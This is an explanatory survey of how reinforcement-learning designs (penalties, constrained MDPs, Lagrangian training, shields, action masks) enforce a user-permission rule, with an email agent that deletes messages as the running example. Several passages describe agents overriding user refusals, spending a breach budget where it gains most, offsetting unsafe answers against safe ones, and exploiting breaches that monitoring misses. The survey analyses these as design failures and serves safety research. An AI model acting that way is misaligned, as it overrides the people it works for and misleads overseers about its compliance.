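- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
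- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: adding the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

An absolute ban violates continuity. Suppose a permitted deletion (A) is worth 10, an untouched mailbox (B) is worth 0, and a breach (C) is worth $10 - L$, where $L$ is the penalty and the cost of asking is left out. A gamble that ends in C with probability $x$ and in A otherwise is worth $10 - xL$, so it is as good as B when $x = 10/L$. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent is indifferent at a 1% risk of a breach. Every finite penalty above 10 has such a break-even point. An absolute ban has none, because the gamble is better than B at zero risk and worse than B at any risk above zero.

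In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give up continuity and add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one particular outcome, however small, is worse than any lottery without it. They prove that the goal then needs two numbers instead of one: the probability of safety and the expected reward given safety. The agent compares policies on the first and uses the second only to break ties. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. Neufeld's agent used the same kind of order, comparing expected violations before expected reward.

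An agent that ranks safety first still has a best policy that does not depend on chance or on where it started. In one example, the agent must reach a target near an unsafe region. A penalty, or a limit that tolerates some risk, gives a shorter path through the region, while ranking safety first gives a path around it. But ranking does not solve the problem of the one-in-a-million revocation. Doing nothing is slightly more likely to be safe than asking and obeying, so the agent does nothing. Shakerinava and colleagues say that ranking is appropriate only where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

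An action filter doesn't have this problem, because it checks only whether permission is in force when the agent tries to delete. The agent doesn't have to minimize the remaining risk of a late revocation, so it can keep tidying the mailbox.

### Getting the best policy right and the rest wrong

Some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, even when no chance is involved. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

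In an email version of this problem, a user has two copies of a folder and wants the agent to delete exactly one. The agent reviews them in turn, and its state shows only the folder in front of it. Deleting the first copy and keeping the second should score best, and so should the reverse. But the total reward is the sum of one part for each folder, so if both policies score best, deleting and keeping must be equally good for each folder. An agent that deletes both copies then scores just as well. Memory again solves the problem. If the state records whether the agent deleted the first copy, the reward can penalize deleting the second as well.

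Abel and colleagues also sampled tasks at random in environments with only a handful of states and actions, and in nearly all of their settings, some tasks had no suitable reward. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A single permission penalty is easier to find. If the designer has a finite list of mailboxes and knows the threshold for each, the largest threshold works for all of them.

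Memory does not remove every limit on what a reward can express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents with several rewards, such as one for tidiness and one for avoiding breaches. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a rule for combining these rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward cannot reproduce "avoid breaches first, then tidy" or "tidy as much as possible while keeping breaches under a limit".

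This is consistent with the email example, where a penalty above 10 leads to the same policy as a ban, because the theorem is about the order of all policies, from best to worst. Skalse and Abate point out that for any single policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy the best. They care about the whole order because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the others.

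In the email example, a penalty of 20 makes asking and obeying the best policy, as it should be, with a score of 5. Asking and deleting regardless comes second with a score of 1, and doing nothing scores 0. If training settles on the second-best policy, the agent overrides every refusal. A penalty above 22.5 puts doing nothing back in second place among the four policies.

No finite penalty correctly ranks every policy that chooses among the four at random. Suppose the penalty is 1,000, and an agent asks and obeys in 99.6% of runs but deletes without asking in the other 0.4%. Its expected reward is $0.996 \times 5 + 0.004 \times (10 - 1{,}000) = 1.02$, which is still better than doing nothing. A larger penalty only lowers the breach rate at which a policy can still beat doing nothing, whereas a ban would rank every policy that ever breaches below doing nothing. So a large enough penalty can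 guarantee good behaviour from a perfectly trained agent, but an imperfectly trained one may score well while still committing occasional breaches.

### Can every rule be rewritten as a utility?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about ethics. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Rival theories often include rules, such as a rule against breaking promises, that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. To "consequentialize" such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism gives the same verdicts. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this can be done for any plausible theory. The method is to count any factor that is relevant to whether an act is right under the theory as relevant to how good the act's outcome is.

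Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes an earlier version of this recipe by the philosopher James Dreier. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, that consequence gets a negative weight that takes priority over all others. Shakerinava and colleagues later derived the same ranking from axioms. Dreier later claimed that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act, which *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* calls the Extensional Equivalence Thesis.

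A permission rule is easy to rewrite as a utility function. Any rule that sorts complete histories into allowed and forbidden can be expressed by giving each allowed history a utility of 1 and each forbidden one 0. The permission automaton can do the sorting. As long as the agent knows what each action will lead to and can avoid a breach, maximizing this utility permits the same acts as following the rule.

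Brown replies that if every theory were consequentialist, the word would mean nothing, and argues that some theories cannot be rewritten as consequentialist. Brown breaks consequentialism into three conditions. "Agent neutrality" requires one ranking of outcomes for everyone. "No moral dilemmas" requires that every situation offer at least one permissible act. "Dominance" requires, roughly, that the verdicts in different situations fit together into a ranking. Brown describes theories that violate each condition.

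Two owners of a shared mailbox could easily create a dilemma for an agent. Suppose one forbids it to delete a message, the other forbids it to keep the message, and the agent must never disobey either owner. Then whatever the agent does is wrong. No utility function reproduces that verdict, because one of the two options always scores at least as well as the other. Under a penalty encoding, the agent would commit the breach with the smaller penalty, though it arguably should stop and tell both owners about the conflict.

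Even where the rewriting succeeds, it settles less for a designer than it might for a philosopher. Brown assumes for simplicity that each act has exactly one outcome, but an email agent acts under uncertainty, so its designer also has to decide how much risk of a breach is acceptable. A yes-or-no rule about histories doesn't specify this. Under the 0-and-1 utility, the agent should minimize the probability of a breach, no matter how much that harms its performance on the task.

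### One breach now or five later

A person can respect a rule by not breaking it, or by trying to make violations of it as rare as possible. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a rule treated in the first way a side constraint. It limits what a person may do now, even when breaking it would prevent more violations of the same rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with promises. Most people think it would be wrong for Abe to break his promise even if that would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one.

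A penalty leads the agent to minimize breaches of the permission rule, even if that means committing one. Suppose the email agent discovers that a script it set up earlier is about to delete five batches without permission. The only way to stop the script is to delete the user's schedule file, which also needs permission, and the user is asleep. Deleting the file incurs a penalty of $L$ and leaving it incurs $5L$, so the agent deletes the file. Raising $L$ does not help, because it also increases the $4L$ difference between the two options. An agent that minimizes expected breaches before considering any reward makes the same choice, because one breach is fewer than five.

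An agent whose breaches are blocked cannot make this trade. If the filter also covers the script, it blocks all six deletions, so there is no trade to make. The case is harder when the script runs outside the filter's reach, because the agent still cannot delete the schedule file and the user loses five batches of mail.

In that case many users would probably prefer the agent that broke the rule once. But if its prediction was wrong and the script would have failed anyway, the agent deleted the user's file for nothing. An agent that may break a rule to prevent worse breaches could also justify many violations by predicting worse ones, and the permission requirement was meant to leave such decisions to the user. A better design might let the agent wake the user, or give it a narrow standing permission to stop its own scripts.

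Consequentialists can accommodate Abe by letting each person rank outcomes differently, so that Abe ranks keeping his own promise above Bert and Carl keeping theirs. For an agent weighing a breach now against its own later breaches, the ranking would have to put avoiding the current breach above avoiding later ones, and so change at every step. A fixed penalty can't do this. Discounting comes closest, but only for distant breaches. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one breach now outweighs five later ones only if they are at least 16 steps away.

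### Where a penalty is the better choice

Penalties have practical advantages. A penalty is one extra term in the reward, so the designer can keep using a standard learning algorithm. It also works when nobody can list in advance which actions lead to a breach, because the agent can learn that from experience. Penalties often do well in tests, too. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalized agents met their safety constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constraints.

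Jiang and colleagues found a similar result on a grid with pits, where the agent had to keep its expected cost under a limit. Their two penalty-based methods stayed under the limit after about 1,000 episodes, while two existing methods for constrained learning did not. Unlike a plain penalty, their penalties take account of the cost so far. They say the size of the penalty may need tuning for each environment, and in their tests a very small penalty had little more effect than none.

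The stronger argument for penalties is that some permissions are preferences the user would trade. A penalty of 20 sets an exchange rate at which one breach cancels the reward from two tidy batches. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy the five conditions above, including that every pair of outcomes is comparable, and should ask whether that is appropriate. These conditions are usually appropriate for minor, reversible actions, but may not be for a deleted tax record.

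The user can undo archiving. Suppose archiving a newsletter is worth 1, asking first subtracts 1 as before, and the user objects to one archived newsletter in ten, where moving it back subtracts 2. Archiving without asking then loses the user 0.2 on average, so the designer can set the penalty at 0.2. The agent archives without asking, for an expected reward of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Under a ban, it would have to ask each time, for an expected reward of $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, or leave the newsletters where they are and get nothing.

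## What does a constrained MDP guarantee?

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer sets a limit on the number of breaches, and training finds the penalty needed to meet it. This differs from using a fixed penalty, where the number of breaches depends on the penalty the designer chose. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives the standard theory, in which a controller optimizes one objective while keeping others within stated limits.

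A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$ to an ordinary MDP. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem in its usual form:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward over a run and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. For the permission rule, the state includes the permission automaton, and the cost is 1 when the agent deletes in any state other than Granted and 0 otherwise. $J_C$ is then the expected number of breaches per run.

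The limit applies to the average over runs, not to each run. A budget of 0.1 allows an average of one breach per ten runs. If each run covers many batches, an agent can meet this budget by committing no breaches in 99 runs and ten in the hundredth.

A budget on the expected number of breaches also limits the probability that a single run contains a breach, because that probability is never higher than the expected number. With a budget of 0.1, at most 10% of runs contain a breach. A designer can also limit that probability directly. Ayton and Williams (2018) note in *Vulcan* that a problem with a limit on the probability of failure is also a CMDP, provided a failure counts as 1 toward the budget and ends the run.

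### The email agent with a budget

Suppose the email agent has a budget of 0.1 breaches per run. If it always asks and then overrides a fraction $p$ of refusals, it commits $0.4p$ breaches and earns $5 + 4p$. The budget allows $p = 0.25$, for an expected reward of 6. The agent could instead delete without asking in 10% of runs and obey in the rest, but that earns only $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$.

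So the best policy asks every time and ignores a quarter of refusals. In 1,000 runs, the user refuses 400 times, and the agent deletes the messages anyway in 100 of those cases. Full obedience earns a reward of 5 per run, and this policy earns one point more because the budget allows those deletions.

The best policy changes with the budget as follows:

| Budget | Best policy | Expected reward | Penalties at which it is among the best |
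|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask and obey | 5 | 10 or more |
| 0.1 | Ask, override a quarter of refusals | 6 | Exactly 10 |
| 0.4 | Ask and delete regardless | 9 | 1.67 to 10 |
| 0.7 | Ask and delete regardless in half of runs, delete without asking in the other half | 9.5 | Exactly 1.67 |
| 1 | Delete without asking | 10 | 0 to 1.67 |

The agent always obeys if the budget is zero or the penalty is above 10. A budget between 0 and 0.4 gives a policy that is not the only optimal one at any penalty. At a penalty of 10, the agent scores equally well whether it overrides none, a quarter or all of the refusals.

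The best policy with a budget of 0.1 has to choose at random, but only after a refusal. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári cites Altman's result that some best policy randomizes in no more states than there are constraints. Szepesvári also points out that randomness is hard to justify to the people it affects. A user would probably not accept that the agent ignored a refusal because of a random number.

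If the designer rules out random choices, the best policy within a budget of 0.1 is to ask and obey. This lowers the reward by 1 and removes every breach. But in larger problems, checking whether any non-random policy can stay within the budget is NP-hard. Ayton and Williams find such policies with an approximate search, which solved a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states in three minutes. A non-random agent that sees different kinds of batches can still use up a budget, for instance by overriding every refusal about one kind.

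### Why a fixed penalty can't replace the budget

Szepesvári illustrates the general problem with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay and get nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to its reward but subtracts 1 from a second score. In the right state, it gets 1 on both the reward and the second score. Only the first step counts, and the second score must average at least zero.

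If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, it should move right in a quarter of those cases, because then the second score averages $-0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 = 0$. Suppose the designer instead adds the second score to the reward with a fixed weight $w$. Moving right is then worth $1 - w$ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves if $w$ is below 1 and never moves if $w$ is above 1. If $w$ is exactly 1, all policies are equally good.

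The best behaviour on the left also depends on how often the agent starts there. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it should move right in two thirds of those cases. In an ordinary MDP, the starting probabilities don't matter, because at least one policy is best from every starting state.

A budget for the email agent has the same weakness. Suppose the user refuses only 10% of requests instead of 40%. An agent that asks and then deletes regardless of the answer causes 0.1 breaches per run, so it can ignore every refusal and still meet the budget. The budget therefore protects each refusal less when users refuse less often. The designer could instead limit the share of refusals that the agent overrides, by adding 1 to the cost for each breach, subtracting 0.25 for each refusal, and setting the budget to zero. But the agent could then commit more breaches within the budget by asking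 for things that the user is sure to refuse.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. The solution is to choose at random between the two moves available at each step. With fixed weights on time in the two regions, the robot either stays in one region forever or spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little to meet both requirements. When both weights are 1, every policy scores the same, so maximizing the score doesn't single out the correct one.

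### How training finds the price

Most training methods for CMDPs use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on the cost that changes during training. They combine the reward and the constraint into

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

The policy tries to make this as large as possible. After each round of training, the program measures the breaches and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

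$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. A fixed penalty is the special case where $\eta$ is zero.

Suppose the budget is 0.1, the step size is 1, and the email agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. The multiplier starts at 0, so the agent deletes without asking, and the multiplier rises by 0.9 per round. After two rounds it is 1.8, and the agent switches to asking but deleting regardless of the answer. The multiplier then rises by 0.3 per round until it reaches 10.2 after round 30.

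The agent then obeys, and the multiplier falls by 0.1 per round to 10.1, 10.0 and 9.9 (assuming the agent also obeys at the tie). At 9.9 the agent overrides every refusal, which raises the multiplier back to 10.2. This cycle repeats every four rounds, with the agent obeying in three and overriding all refusals in one. The averages are 0.1 breaches and a reward of 6, as they should be, but no single round produces the best policy.

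People usually deploy the policy from the last round, so if training stops at a random point in the cycle, there is a one in four chance that the deployed agent overrides every refusal. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees about averages hide such swings. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a designer could keep every policy from training and pick one at random for each run, but this takes a lot of memory and an individual policy may still go far over the limit.

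A correct multiplier does not guarantee a correct policy. At $\lambda = 10$, obeying gives $L = 5 - 10(0 - 0.1) = 6$, and overriding every refusal gives $L = 9 - 10(0.4 - 0.1) = 6$. Both values equal the best reward achievable within the budget. This equality, called strong duality, holds for CMDPs if some policy stays strictly under the budget. But obeying earns only 5, and overriding every refusal exceeds the budget.

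Several methods make the final policy reliable. Ding and colleagues add terms that favour some randomness in the policy and keep the multiplier small, and they prove that the policy approaches the best one. If the designer also trains with a slightly stricter budget than the real one, the final policy can stay within the real budget.

Lu and colleagues use an older technique, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In the email example with $\lambda = 10$, the score for overriding a fraction $p$ of refusals becomes

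$$6 - \frac{\beta}{2}(0.4p - 0.1)^2$$

for moderate values of the weight $\beta$. The tie is gone, and the score is highest at $p = 0.25$. No fixed penalty per breach could do this, because the squared term depends on the average over all runs. Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy gets close to the best one in problems small enough to list every state and action, and in a class of simple larger ones. On simulated robots, their method did about as well as established ones.

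### Keeping the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the switching continue after deployment. They add the multiplier to the agent's state and train a policy that can respond to any value of it. Once deployed, the policy stays fixed, but the system keeps updating the multiplier based on what the agent does.

The multiplier then serves as a memory, much like the permission automaton. In the email example, it tracks how far the agent's past breaches exceed its allowance. Once the multiplier has fallen below 10, after enough runs in which the agent obeys refusals, the agent overrides them until it is back up to 10.

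They prove that, with probability one, the long-run average meets every limit and the reward comes within a small distance of the best possible. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a robot's time, all 100 test runs met all four requirements. The proof assumes that some policy does strictly better than every limit. The email agent has such a policy when its breach budget is 0.1, but not when it is zero, because it can't commit fewer than zero breaches.

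The guarantee holds over a single long run, which is stronger than holding only on average across hypothetical runs. Applied to permission, however, it allows the agent to ignore a user if it has listened to enough others. An auditor who saw only its recent good behaviour would therefore be wrong to expect that behaviour to continue.

### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Despite these difficulties, *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper about deep learning in general, argues that designers should use constraints for any non-negotiable requirement. Its first reason is that there may be no fixed penalty that gives the right solution. Its example is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If a penalty $c \sin x$ replaces the constraint, the minimum is at $\pi/2$ when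 $c$ is below 1, which violates the limit, and at 0 when $c$ is above 1, which is stricter than necessary.

This is worse than the email example, where the right policy is at least tied for best at a penalty of 10. When an agent can mix policies at random, the best reward is a concave function of the budget, meaning each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. Some penalty therefore always makes the right policy at least tied for best. A neural network may not be able to represent every mixture, so this may not hold for one. The Lagrangian method did find the right answer in the cosine problem for limits from 0.1 to 0.8, but only after Ramirez and colleagues damped the changes in the multiplier. Without damping, the method oscillated or got stuck.

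Ramirez and colleagues also argue that tuning penalties takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties covering six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The penalty that came closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run. Using the multiplier made a run only about 2% to 5% slower.

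Their last reason is accountability. Anyone can check whether an agent stays within a budget of 0.1 breaches per run, and anyone can see that raising the budget to 0.2 weakens the promise. In the email example, lowering the penalty from 12 to 9 takes the agent from obeying every refusal to obeying none, yet the change looks like routine tuning.

They discuss five objections:

- Some quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, and a penalty suits these better.
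- Penalties are simple and work with standard training software. Ramirez and colleagues reply that Lagrangian methods can use most of the same software.
- A penalty is often good enough in practice. They reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.
- Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and training may oscillate or diverge. They regard this as a reason to improve the methods.
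- A model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. Penalties have this problem too.

For a rule that allows no breaches at all, I would expect the argument about accountability to matter most.

A large enough penalty can also enforce such a rule. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to the amount by which a limit is exceeded, and when the budget is zero, every breach exceeds the limit. The designer still has to find a large enough penalty, whereas a multiplier rises automatically until the breaches stop. If it never stops rising, the limit is probably impossible to meet.

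A budget of zero has the same problem as an infinite penalty, because with a one-in-a-million risk of a late revocation, only an agent that never deletes can meet it. A budget of one in a million lets the agent delete after a yes, which uses 60% of the budget. The agent uses the rest to override one refusal in a million.

### Budgets in language-model training

Developers already train language models with constraints, though usually to limit harmful answers. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. Safe RLHF learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and uses a multiplier to maximize expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm under a threshold.

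A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give many unsafe answers. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. Any score above 0 is unsafe, but the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit. They call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started with a model that met the average limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under the same limit did not make it safer. When they counted safe answers as 0 so that they could not offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe answers fell.

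A count of breaches can't go below zero, so with a budget of zero nothing can offset a breach. With a budget of 0.1 breaches per run on average, nine clean runs offset one run with a single breach.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to GRPO, a common way to fine-tune language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far it is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If the program adds the reward and the weighted costs before dividing, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and the other costs. The method therefore scales the reward and each cost separately before adding them. Each cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so each limit applies to the rate of violations, like the budget on breaches.

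They tested the method on a driving benchmark with a model of 3 billion parameters. The constrained versions aimed for 99% compliance with each of three rules. These are the results on the benchmark's real scenes:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Right direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, zero reward after any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.612 |
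| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.623 |
| Older Lagrangian method (PPO-Lagrangian) | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |

Both constrained methods beat the fixed weights, and Constrained GRPO had the best overall score, but neither met all three limits. Constrained GRPO left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, when its limit was 1%. The benchmark's scenes are harder than most of those used in training, so this doesn't show that training failed. A user would still experience it as a broken limit.

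Giving zero reward after any violation did worse than no reinforcement learning at all. Girgis and colleagues explain that an agent gets little information about how to improve if its score is zero whatever else it does.

One experiment rewarded short answers to grade-school mathematics problems and made correctness a constraint. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 88.7% of the problems right, compared with 76.8% for a competing method that combined the two goals without constraints. PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better than both, at 89.1%.

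*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the constraint, as a trade-off between reward and cost, while the model generates an answer.

### Breaches during training and errors in measurement

The budget applies to the finished policy, and an agent may go far over it while learning. In the email example, the first 30 rounds average 0.44 breaches per run. If each round uses 100 runs, that is 1,320 breaches, when the budget would allow 300. A larger step size shortens this period but makes the later swings bigger. These breaches don't matter in a simulated mailbox, but they would with real users. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2023) presents algorithms that keep average costs bounded while the agent is still learning.

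The training program also has to estimate the breach rate from a sample. An agent with a true rate of 0.1 will typically commit between 4 and 16 breaches in 100 runs, so it can easily look much better or worse than it is. Checking a small budget takes far more data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 runs without a breach, and no number of runs can establish that the rate is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with a stated probability.

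Breaches that the system misses do not count towards the budget. If the system detects only half of all breaches, an email agent with a budget of 0.1 breaches per run will commit 0.2, overriding half of all refusals. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) warns that constrained methods usually assume a usable signal of violations, which outdated delegations and unlogged tool calls can undermine.

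Even with perfect measurement, an agent has a reason to use its whole budget. Girgis and colleagues observed this in a small grid world, where the agent was allowed to step on lava or run its battery low in at most 1% of cases. Under their preferred method, both rates rose towards the limit during training. A designer who sets a budget of 0.1 as a safety margin should therefore expect about 0.1 breaches per run.

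The agent will also use the budget where it gains the most. Suppose half of all batches are worth 50 instead of 10, and the user refuses 40% of requests about either kind. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy obeys every refusal about the small batches and overrides half of the refusals about the large ones. If users care most about the large batches, the budget allows the breaches they mind most.

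### Limits that hold in every run

A stricter kind of constraint applies to each run separately. Sauté RL, a method from 2022, adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget is used up. Jiang and colleagues' running total works similarly. Breaches come in whole numbers, so a limit of 0.1 in every run allows none, and the email agent goes back to asking for permission and obeying the answer.

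A limit of one breach per run is a weak guarantee, because the best policy can commit exactly one breach in every run. Suppose a run has ten batches. The best policy overrides the first refusal and obeys the rest. If the user has agreed to the first nine requests, the agent deletes the last batch without asking, because the limit still allows one breach.

For agents that run indefinitely, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. This rules out a policy that keeps to the limit in most runs but exceeds it in a few, though it still allows individual violations at a steady rate within that limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets limits for individual states, so good behaviour in one state can't offset violations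 in another.

All of these methods still rely on training to find a policy that respects the limit. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly whenever the problem's structure allows it. A permission rule can often be enforced this way, because the automaton can identify a breach before it happens and the designer can then make the deletion unavailable.

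## What does a shield guarantee, and on what conditions?

A shield is an action filter that designers compute from a formal rule and a model of the environment. It comes with a proof that the agent will never break the rule, during training or later use, as long as the model is accurate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from research on reactive systems, which are programs that keep responding to inputs.

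A shield blocks actions that could make a later breach of the rule unavoidable, as well as those that break it immediately, whereas a simple filter checks only for immediate breaches. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

### Computing a shield

The designer first writes the rule as an automaton that enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule. The permission automaton needs only this one extra state. The designer then writes an abstract model of the environment that lists what could happen after each action. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything that does not affect the rule, such as the text of the newsletters.

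The automaton and the model together define a safety game. In each round the environment produces an event, such as a reply from the user, and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the automaton never enters the error state. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve the game by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the agent has already broken the rule.
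2. Mark every state from which, whatever the agent does, some event could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.

The unmarked states form the winning region $W$. From any of them, the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. In game state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield allows the actions

$$\{a \in A : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

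where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once the agent opens it. The tank could gain 6 litres in that time, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

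Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the agent could no longer be sure of keeping the rule afterwards.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A "preemptive" shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A "post-posed" shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the email agent tries to delete an email without permission, a post-posed shield might replace the deletion with a request for permission. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

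A post-posed shield works with an already trained agent, which needs no information about the shield. If the shield is used during training, the designer has to decide whether to penalize the agent for actions the shield replaces. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the trained agent may still choose unsafe actions either way, so the shield has to stay on.

They tested shields on five small tasks:

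| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | The shielded agent reached the top reward; an unshielded one with large penalties did not |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only an agent that ranked three actions, with no penalty for replaced ones, found the best path |
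| Simulated car | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | Not reported | Similar scores, and no violations with the shield |
| Water tank | No overflow, no running dry, no rapid switching | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

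The models of the two grids were exact, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

### Action masks and the email agent

If deletion takes effect at once, the email agent's shield needs no look-ahead. The designer removes "delete" from the list of actions unless the permission automaton is in Granted, which leaves "ask and obey" as the best policy. The designer does not have to calculate a penalty, and the agent could not delete after a refusal even if the batch were worth 10,000.

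This simple version does not need a model of the mailbox. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, describes a supervisor that blocks actions depending on how the agent reached its current state. For example, it can stop a robot with a faulty motor from turning right twice in a row. Chen proves that designers can build such a supervisor without knowing how the environment behaves.

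The usual way to stop a neural network from choosing an action is to mask it. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a very large negative number, which makes their probabilities practically zero. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four equally likely actions, where masking one raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33. They prove that standard training methods still work with a mask.

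They also compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game where the agent gathers resources. On larger maps, more of the possible actions are invalid. A random choice of which unit to command is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 288 on the largest. These are the average rewards per game at the end of training:

| Map | Best of four penalty settings | Mask | Mask removed after training |
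|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

The largest penalty earned nothing even on the smallest map, because it discouraged the agent from exploring.

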